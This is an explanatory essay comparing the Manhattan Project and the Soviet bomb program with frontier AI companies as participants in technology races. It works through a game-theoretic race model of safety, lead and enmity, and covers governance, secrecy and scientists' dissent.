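# State Weapons Programs and Private AI Companies as Participants in Technology Races

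## What makes a race participant hurry or stop

In a technology race, several organizations try to develop the same technology, each expecting that whoever succeeds first will gain something the others cannot. These organizations are the race participants, and each decides how fast and how carefully to work. In the nuclear race, the participants were state weapons programs, which governments owned or directed, funded from their budgets and ran for military ends. In the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most participants are frontier AI companies, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Both kinds of participant face race incentives, which are anything that rewards them for going faster or spending less on safety. How strong those incentives are, and who can resist them, depends considerably on how the participant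 is set up.

### Los Alamos in 1944, Anthropic in 2026

The US government founded the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1943 solely to design the atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime weapons program, according to the American Institute of Physics. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, set its pace and priorities, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Workers learned only what their own tasks required, a practice called compartmentalization. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on weekly colloquia for the senior scientists, but that openness did not extend outside the laboratory. From December 1943 the security office censored private mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies, according to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific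 and Technical Information. Residents who met a friend from outside by chance had to give the security force a detailed report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. By the end of the war, five thousand people shared one mailing address, a post office box in Santa Fe.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to its share prospectus (cited in thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its founders were OpenAI researchers who doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely and left in 2021 to start a competitor (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. In November it went public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The prospectus included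 a warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (cited in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Five features separate the two organizations, and each of them could plausibly change how much a participant gains by hurrying.

| Feature | Los Alamos, 1944 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The US government | Customers, and investors who expect a return |
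| Who can order a stop | Groves, and the president above him | The board and, behind it, a trust and the founders |
| Whether staff can leave | Even a trip outside needed permission | Yes, including to a rival or to found one |
| What is secret | Nearly everything, including the town's purpose | The trained models and the methods; the products are on sale |
| What winning brings | A decisive weapon in a war | Income now, and possibly something much larger later |

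Anthropic's unusual structure means that, on paper, a handful of people could slow the company down over its investors' objections. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concluded that public shareholders will have "zero voice". That is slightly too strong, since their shares do carry votes,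 but the founders can always outvote them on ordinary matters.

### AGI, and the claim that there is a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, is the prize that makes AI look like a race rather than an ordinary market. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines AGI more strictly, requiring at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. A system that did most office work superbly but failed at one kind of reasoning would not qualify under that definition. Race participants who define AGI differently may also disagree about whether anyone has achieved it.

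Levin and Maas give the usual argument for why being first to AGI might matter so much. AGI would bring economic, scientific and military advantages at once. It might also improve itself, with each version designing a better one, until it was far ahead of every rival system. The first state to have it could then dominate the others. Levin and Maas expect states to stay fairly relaxed while AGI looks remote. The incentive would change suddenly once the remaining work looked like engineering, as it did for the atomic bomb by 1942. Each state would then do better by sprinting, whatever the other did, although both might prefer that neither sprinted (a prisoner's dilemma).

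One of Levin and Maas's premises has become less plausible. They thought an effort the size of the Manhattan Project was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". The project took about 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, which they scaled to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. Anthropic has since agreed to pay a single supplier of computing power, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month, or some $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is in place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

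The companies are clearly racing in the everyday sense. WGCU calls OpenAI and Anthropic "neck-and-neck competitors", and on thezvi's reading the prospectus claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of building better AI. The prospectus's warnings about competitors are weaker evidence than they look, because lawyers use a prospectus to list every way a company could lose money. In a stricter sense of "race", first place brings something that second place cannot have, and the idea that AGI would do this remains a conjecture. So far several companies are selling similar products and earning from them at the same time, as happens in a market with no single winner.

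A participant's lead is how far it is ahead of the participant in second place. In AI, one theft can erase a lead, because whoever copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has the model without having paid for the research or the training. The thief needs computers to run the model, but a serious rival already owns those, whereas someone who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, while stopping a state requires security at the top of the scale. Companies may well have improved in the two years since, but a lead that can be stolen this way is worth less than the same lead in a technology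 that is hard to copy.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to calculate exactly how much safety a lead allows, under strong assumptions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce speed one for one, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and leads to disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

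A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity: how much worse a participant rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as being just as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, where a team would prefer the disaster, and leave it aside.)

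Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the runner-up then has two options.

- It can accept second place. The leader's system is safe with probability *s*, and a safe rival is worth 1 − *e*, so the runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own precautions until its score passes the leader's. Since it starts Δ behind, its safety level has to be just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and expects about *s* − Δ.

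Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the runner-up to overtake, and therefore chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

The paper gives this rule too, arguing briefly that at Δ/*e* the runner-up's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. The derivation above assumes that the leader chooses first and the runner-up responds. If both choose at once, the algebra also allows a worse outcome, in which the runner-up drops all its precautions and the leader has to come down to *s* = Δ to stay in front. But disaster would be certain if the runner-up won without precautions, and with *e* below 1 it has no reason to want to win that way.

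With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.25, it chooses *s* = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%, even though the technology and the participants' skills are unchanged. If the leader chose *s* = 0.9 in the second case, the runner-up would overtake, because it would expect 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 from waiting and almost 0.7 from overtaking at a safety level just under 0.7. At *s* = 0.8, both options are worth 0.6, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If enmity falls to 0.2 or below, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

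These percentages are not real-world estimates, because nobody has measured *e* for a government or a company, and the one-for-one exchange between safety and speed is an assumption. Only the direction of the effects might apply to real races. A longer lead allows a participant to be more cautious, while enmity reduces that caution.

### More teams and more information

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. Since no team can gain more than one point of score by abandoning safety, a large µ describes a technology in which skill mostly decides the race, and a small µ one in which recklessness does. They then compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability (their own included), each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. Putting *e* = 1 and µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances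 of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, extra teams add danger by shrinking the leader's average lead, on which its safety depends. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so with µ = 2, going from two teams to five halves it from 0.67 to 0.33. When teams have no information about capabilities, a team that trims its precautions slightly gains the same small chance of winning however many rivals it has. But it bears the added risk only when it wins, which happens less often with more rivals. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows, and the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

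Unexpectedly, the model finds that a race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. A team that knows everyone's capability takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, which can happen just as easily to a strong team. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little. For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because the best team is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

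AI companies seem to be close to the case of public knowledge, because they sell their models and a rival can test a new one on the day of its release. A secret wartime weapons laboratory is closer to the private case, which is usually less dangerous when the participants are bitter enemies. That is not enough reason for AI companies to copy the secrecy of Los Alamos, because Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy gets in the way of trust. They recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity.

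### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model earn nothing until the race is over. A frontier AI company earns money during the race, and its next release brings in customers before anyone knows how safe the whole line of development will be. A small extension of the model, which is not in the paper, shows the effect of this income. If first place brings an immediate income *b* whether or not a disaster follows, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ + *b*, and the leader's safety level drops to (Δ − *b*)/*e*, provided that lies between 0 and 1. With a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.25 and *b* = 0.1, the safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Income can also raise safety if customers refuse to buy unreliable products. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world.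 Those respects presumably include the faults that customers notice.

A second difficulty is that the model gives each team a single enmity, *e*, but people in the same company can have different financial stakes in who wins. An investor whose whole stake is the share price may lose nearly everything if a competitor wins, even if it wins safely, while an employee who mainly wants AI to turn out well may lose very little. How the company behaves depends on whose *e* governs the decision, so it again matters who can order a stop.

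Capabilities in the model are also fixed and independent of one another. In reality, people change employers and take what they know with them, which shortens the lead of the team they leave. Sometimes they found a new team, as Anthropic's founders did, which adds a competitor. In the model, both changes increase the danger when capabilities are public. The model leaves out the opposite effect, in which employees who are free to leave can use that freedom to make their employer more careful.

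The model also has no authority above the teams, and it does not let a team stop. The most a team can do is choose complete safety (*s* = 1) and accept that it may lose. An authority that did not care which team won would have zero enmity toward all of them and would want *s* = 1 from whichever came first. Groves was in a similar position within his own project, which pursued two routes to the bomb at once, uranium separation and plutonium production, as K-25 Atomic History Center's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. He had no need to let the two routes compete at the expense of safety. Nobody held that position between the United States and Germany. The reader on LessWrong proposed adding a government regulator to the model, which makes sense for AI companies in one country. The US government has authority over both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has none over their competitors in China, and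 it may have high enmity toward them.

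## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1946

When scientists first warned the president about a German bomb, nobody in the United States had the authority over atomic research that Groves later held. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered uranium fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret, feared that Germany would be the first to turn fission into a weapon. In August 1939 he drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

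The letter brought the scientists a committee and $6,000, but not yet a program that could take part in a race. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) reports that the effort had flagged by 1941. A British committee revived it by calculating that a bomb would need much less uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily) than American scientists had thought. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, heard this from a British colleague and pressed the leaders of American war research to go faster. Roosevelt approved a larger program in October 1941, and crash research began on December 6, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

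### What the Army could command

Groves took over the project in September 1942. Within days he had authority to claim scarce materials under AAA, the government's highest emergency rating, whenever a lower one was too slow. Copper was so short that the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets of a uranium plant. In 1943 it was using an estimated half or more of all the Army's construction labor and steel, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project: An In Depth History of the Atomic Bomb in World War II*. The project also took property under the War Powers Act. The boys' school at Los Alamos learned in early December 1942 that the Army was taking its buildings, and the school taught through Christmas so that the pupils could finish the term.

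Scientists were harder to commandeer. Groves complained that, as civilians, they were completely free to choose their jobs, and most of the good ones already had war work. Seidel reports that Los Alamos badly wanted one physicist whom the president of the University of Illinois did not release until August 1943.

The Army funded the project from general lines in its budget, such as "expediting production", which did not reveal the bomb to Congress. In February 1944, when the coming year's costs had grown too large to fund this way, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

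| Site | Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium-235, and a pilot plant for plutonium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Design and assembly of the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Materials, other research, heavy water, overheads | $237 million | 13% |

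Most of the cost therefore lay in making the explosive material, which a rival could not get by stealing a design.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but high turnover meant that many more people took part. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates from the Army's personnel records that about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945. Los Alamos employed at most a couple of thousand of them. At the Hanford construction site, an average of 20% of the workers left every month, and three resigned for every one who was dismissed. Some resigned because they were ill, had found another job or disliked the conditions, but only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages.

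These resignations show that some of the program's staff could leave. If a carpenter at Hanford quit, the project would hire a replacement, and the carpenter had learned no secrets that would have helped a rival. The restrictions on movement mattered most at Los Alamos, where one person could leave with knowledge of a large part of the design.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

Although the government owned the plants, private companies built and ran most of them. The Army first chose the engineering firm Stone and Webster as overall contractor, but by October 1942 the work had become too complicated for one company. Groves wanted the chemical manufacturer DuPont to take over plutonium. On October 31 he told its officials that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

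DuPont did not want the job, because nuclear reactors were far outside its experience and its engineers were already overstretched. It sent a group of them for a week to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists were designing the reactors. On November 10 its officials told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 if every assumption turned out favorably, but that the odds were poor. According to one Nuclear Museum account, Roosevelt settled the matter with a telephone call. But Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, recalled that Groves had passed on Roosevelt's wishes, and the government's official history gives the same account. On December 1 Groves issued a letter of intent, a provisional agreement that let the work start at once.

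That official history appeared in August 1945, days after Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* sets out the terms of the full contract:

- The government paid all the costs. It also gave DuPont an allowance for administrative expenses, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend.
- DuPont received a fixed fee of one dollar. The company had asked for no fee at all, but the lawyers needed one, according to the passage from Groves's memoirs in *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. It eventually collected 67 cents, because the work ended before the contract's stated term.
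- DuPont gained no patent rights, and the government owned whatever the work produced. Roosevelt had ordered the government to control the field through patents, and the Army put a standard clause to that effect into all its later contracts, as its own history, *General Patents*, records.
- The government protected DuPont against losses, including those from hazards that nobody could yet estimate. Roosevelt personally initialed his approval of this.

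DuPont had asked for these terms partly to protect its reputation. It had sold explosives to the Allies in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". In exchange, it insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and the Chicago physicists, who had expected to lead that work, became its advisers.

In the race model, DuPont's immediate income from success, *b*, was zero. It would earn no more by finishing early or by spending less on precautions. The contract also removed the usual financial reason for care, since the government would pay for an accident. DuPont's remaining reason for care was its habit of building in a margin. It built 2,004 fuel channels into the first Hanford reactor, although some of the Chicago physicists thought 1,500 would be enough and resented the time spent on more. When the reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of fission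 absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped, and the spare channels let the engineers add enough uranium to restart it.

DuPont was unusual in refusing a profit. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, took an ordinary monthly fee on top of its costs. But a fee fixed in advance is a weak incentive to race, and neither company could sell the product to anyone else. DuPont did not want the next contract either, and in September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford. It left in the autumn of 1946 despite a plea from the secretary of war.

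### The university that did not know what it was running

The University of California became the contractor for Los Alamos after the government had already chosen the site, the director and much of the equipment. Seidel calls the contract an afterthought. Groves wanted a military laboratory with scientists in uniform. The physicists I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, objected, and employment by a university was the compromise.

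The first step was a letter of January 23, 1943, in which the civilian agency in charge of war research proposed a $150,000 contract for seven months of "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer. On February 13 Groves and Oppenheimer began negotiating with Robert Underhill, secretary to the university's governing board, the Regents, who also managed its money. They told him that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. He agreed a week later. On February 25 Groves and James Conant, one of the leaders of war research, wrote to Oppenheimer with the terms of the compromise. The laboratory would be civilian until at least January 1944, after which its scientists and engineers would become commissioned officers. The final contract with the Army followed on April 15.

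The arrangement made the university responsible for payroll and purchasing but gave it no say in the work. No university representative at Los Alamos had authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that Underhill had difficulty insuring the laboratory because at first he did not know which state it was in. In November 1943, Lawrence came to his office, locked the door, drew the curtains and told him about the bomb. The university's president, Robert Sproul, still did not know about it and got into trouble for speculating in public about a death ray.

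The university had little to gain financially. It had received about $2.5 million more for overheads than it needed on its other wartime research contracts, and it put half toward pensions and returned the rest. According to Pelfrey's *History's Coils* (2018), Sproul saw Los Alamos as a temporary service to the war effort, and in 1946 he said he would be "very happy" to be rid of bomb making.

The scientists had more influence over the arrangement than the university did. Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the Army put the staff in uniform, and the Army never did. His credible threat to leave changed how a state weapons program was governed, but not its purpose. AI employees have since used such threats much more openly.

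### Secrecy and safety

Security officers vetted recruits and turned away a great many applicants for Oak Ridge and Hanford. Most of those who got through never learned what they were making. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, Bill Wilcox recalled that when he asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, he was told it was secret. Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents by the end of the war and did not appear on maps, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*.

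This compartmentalization could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a colleague from Los Alamos, on a visit to Oak Ridge, saw workers storing uranium solution in large tanks. The workers did not know that water slows neutrons down, so that a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction. The Army had withheld this information because it was about bombs. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers were informed. The Army gave way, and the plant changed its procedures.

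Groves disliked but tolerated the open discussion that Oppenheimer allowed among the scientists inside Los Alamos, and it probably saved the plutonium bomb. The original plan was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In April 1943 Seth Neddermeyer suggested surrounding a sphere of plutonium with explosives and crushing it inward. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on armor-piercing charges, visited that year and proposed a faster version. Edward Teller and Hans Bethe then pointed out that this would compress the metal and make it explode more efficiently. In the summer of 1944 measurements on plutonium from a reactor showed that the gun would be too slow, because the material would begin to react before the pieces met. The laboratory reorganized around Neddermeyer's idea. People who knew only their own tasks probably could not have developed the alternative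 in time.

### What the Americans believed about Germany

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942. Germany had the discoverers of fission and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. It also had uranium and controlled a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors. American scientists assumed that Germany had started work on a bomb first.

That belief explains how much technical risk the Americans took. Each reactor at the plutonium plant had to work at more than a million times the power of the only one in existence, which ran at 0.2 kilowatts. The designers had half a milligram of plutonium to study. The Smyth Report says that in peacetime no engineer "in his right mind" would have attempted this in a single step. The pilot plant at Oak Ridge, which should have come first, started too late to guide most of the design. But Groves did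 take the precaution of moving the main plant from Tennessee to the remote Hanford site, because an accident might have spread radioactive material over populated areas.

The German effort was small. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb program, mainly because the physicists thought it would take three or four years and the army needed the labor and materials sooner. Research on a reactor continued. The race model shows why overestimating a rival, as the Americans did, can be dangerous. At *e* = 1, a team that believes it is level with its rival takes no precautions, even if its true lead is 1 or more, which would let it win with complete safety.

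Groves did try to find out whether Germany was close to a bomb. From late 1943 an intelligence mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies through Italy and then through France and Germany. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had not worked on the bomb and so had little to reveal if the Germans captured him. In late November 1944, in Strasbourg, the mission seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German project. The papers showed that Germany had no way to produce uranium-235 in quantity and had not achieved a chain reaction, which the Chicago physicists had done two years earlier. Goudsmit concluded that there was no German bomb. Groves kept the mission going until it had found the unfinished German reactor in April 1945 and rounded up most of the physicists.

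### Why the work went on

Goudsmit remembered telling an Army officer that the Americans would now not need to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

The news from Strasbourg hardly affected spending. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, posted the monthly figures in a comment on Wellerstein's article. By the end of November 1944, the project had spent about $1.23 billion, or about 70% of its total through August 1945. Monthly spending had peaked at $111 million in August 1944 and was already falling as construction finished. In May 1945, when Germany surrendered, it was $69 million, the highest of any month that year.

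In February 1945 Groves and the senior scientists froze the design to test a bomb in July. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered. The race with Germany therefore explains why the project began and how large it became, but not its pace in the last few months.

The war with Japan is part of the explanation, since each month of fighting killed many people and the bomb might end it. Diplomacy also mattered, and Groves pressed for a test before Harry Truman, who had become president in April, met Stalin at Potsdam in mid-July. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, had also warned Roosevelt that the project's cost was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring a relentless investigation. Officials who had hidden that much spending from Congress needed a result to show for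 it, much as a company needs results to show its investors.

### The scientist who left and the scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 a British colleague told him that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. He showed that it was full of errors, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He left on Christmas Eve and is the only scientist known to have quit the project because the Germans had given up.

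In 1985, Rotblat recalled asking others why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and planned to worry about its control afterwards. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide. Rotblat disagreed with them and was writing forty years later. But his account fits how few people left, even though by the spring of 1945 nobody at Los Alamos could still have believed in a German bomb.

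Organized dissent came from Chicago, where the main work was already finished and people had time to think about the consequences. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. The report argued that such an attack would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island instead. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, answered that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war.

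In July, Szilard followed with a petition signed by 70 scientists. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibility himself. The petition went through Army channels and did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Even in Chicago, few scientists wanted to forgo using the bomb altogether. In a poll of 150 scientists there that month, 46% chose the most popular option, which was to use the bomb on Japan in a limited way and then offer another chance to surrender. Only 2% wanted to keep it secret and not use it.

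Neither document called for work on the bomb to stop. By then the bomb was almost ready, the scientists were arguing about how it should be used, and the government no longer needed most of them to use it. Their bargaining power had been greatest in 1942 and 1943, when they were most afraid of Germany and least inclined to use that power. The large departures came after the war. More than 10,000 people left in September 1945, and the project kept shrinking while Congress argued over who should control atomic energy.

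### Was there a race at all?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, has argued that the Manhattan Project's scientists were mistaken to think they were in a close race with Germany, which had decided against a sprint for the bomb in 1942. He writes that the United States would not have sprinted without the scientists' advocacy or succeeded without their labor, so their main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. With a later start, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death, when international control stood a better chance. Belfield regards the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as a repeat of this mistake. He advises anyone who believes they are in a race to make sure that a rival really is sprinting, to distrust demands for secrecy, and not to surrender the influence that experts have before the work is done.

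The scientists' best defense is that they could not have known whether Germany was building a bomb. Building an American one made sense if *pH* was greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance, on the evidence of the time, that Germany was building a bomb, *H* is the harm an American bomb would prevent if so, and *C* is the harm done by making nuclear weapons arrive sooner. With Hitler as the rival, *H* was enormous, and in 1942 nobody could responsibly have called *p* negligible. Belfield largely accepts this defense, saying that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), he and Christian Ruhl agree that vigilance is critical.

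His estimate of a decade is the weakest part of the case. The 1939 letter achieved little by itself, and the British calculations were what got the program moving. Britain might therefore have gone ahead without the Americans, though much more slowly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies at Los Alamos. It would have taken longer with nothing to copy, but nobody can say by how much.

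The defense also applies to only part of the project. After Strasbourg, *p* was close to zero, and the case for building the bomb had to rest on Japan or the Soviet Union, neither of which had been Szilard's or Rotblat's reason for supporting it. Because of secrecy, most of the staff didn't learn how low *p* was as early as Goudsmit did. But Germany's surrender in May 1945 was public, and the scientists at Los Alamos worked faster after it.

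## Soviet and American weapons laboratories, 1946–1990s

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin signed an order that made the atomic bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority. The country had started a uranium project during the war, but the historian David Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he says that more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific leader, to spare no expense.

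### Beria's committee

The order put a Special Committee of nine in charge. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, and only two of its members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945; Wilson Center) gave the committee its own line in the state budget and barred other organizations from interfering in the program's plants, or asking about their work, without special permission. Beria also took control of all foreign intelligence about atomic bombs. The committee had ten days to list the institutes and factories it wanted to take over, whereas Groves had needed to persuade DuPont to take on the plutonium work.

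Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, and left the committee. He then lost his institute and worked for years at his country house, but he survived. Holloway says that scientists could decline to join, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project twice before he worked on the hydrogen bomb. Publicly opposing the program would have been dangerous.

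### Arzamas-16

In April 1946 the Soviet government founded a design bureau, KB-11, to do the job Los Alamos had done. The Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946) made a deputy minister, Pavel Zernov, its head and the physicist Yuli Khariton its chief designer. Zernov and Khariton set up the bureau around a factory in Sarov, a small town with a former monastery. Sarov then disappeared from Soviet maps. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory's cover name was at first Arzamas-60, after a city 60 kilometers away, and soon became Arzamas-16.

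Life at the site was much better than in the rest of the country. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov's *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* includes a June 1946 resolution that raised employees' salaries by 75 to 100% for as long as they worked there. It promised the scientists and managers three meals a day while other Soviet citizens had ration cards. It also ordered 1,000 meters of silk, an aircraft for trips to Moscow and a library that would receive new fiction as well as physics. Employees' homes elsewhere stayed reserved for them.

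Sakharov had half a comfortable cottage and an enormous salary, according to the biographical website sakharov.space, and lived almost completely cut off from the outside world. In 1969 he gave away his savings of 139,000 rubles, which would have taken an ordinary worker about a century to earn. He explained in his memoirs that he had spent little because he had hardly left the laboratory in his 19 years there.

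Sakharov described Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons laboratory where he worked, as a cross between a modern research institute and a large prison camp. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Beria had a separate system of secret camps that supplied labor to the atomic project. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), drawing on a reunion of Soviet bomb workers, reports that prisoners at Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, received new sentences when they finished their old ones. They were then sent to Siberia so that they could not talk about what they had built. The article adds that a few former prisoners reached the West and told its intelligence services about the program.

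The Soviet scientists lived well, but they were afraid. Each nuclear plant had an official known as Beria's representative, who watched the director. One of these officials told Khariton at a banquet how many letters he received denouncing Khariton, and said he believed none of them. Khariton was an easy target because he was Jewish, had taken his doctorate in Cambridge, and had a mother living in Jerusalem. PBS repeats a story that, after the first successful test, Beria gave the highest honor to those he would have shot if it had failed, and a lesser one to those he would have imprisoned. Holloway doubts that anyone drew up such a list, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

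The laboratory's progress after Beria's fall suggests that it did not depend on fear alone. Stalin died in March 1953, and Beria's colleagues arrested him in June. The laboratory tested its first hydrogen bomb that August and a far better design in November 1955, when nobody expected to be shot for a failure. The scientists still had privileges, lived in isolation and believed their work was necessary. Sakharov wrote that he had regarded himself as a soldier in a scientific war. His rewards after the 1953 test included a Stalin Prize and a luxurious country house, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*.

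### What Fuchs supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and spied for the Soviet Union. In September 1945 he told a courier how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* describes how Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb the next month. Fuchs had also explained why the gun design would not work with plutonium. Soviet physicists had no plutonium, so they could not have made the measurements that revealed the problem.

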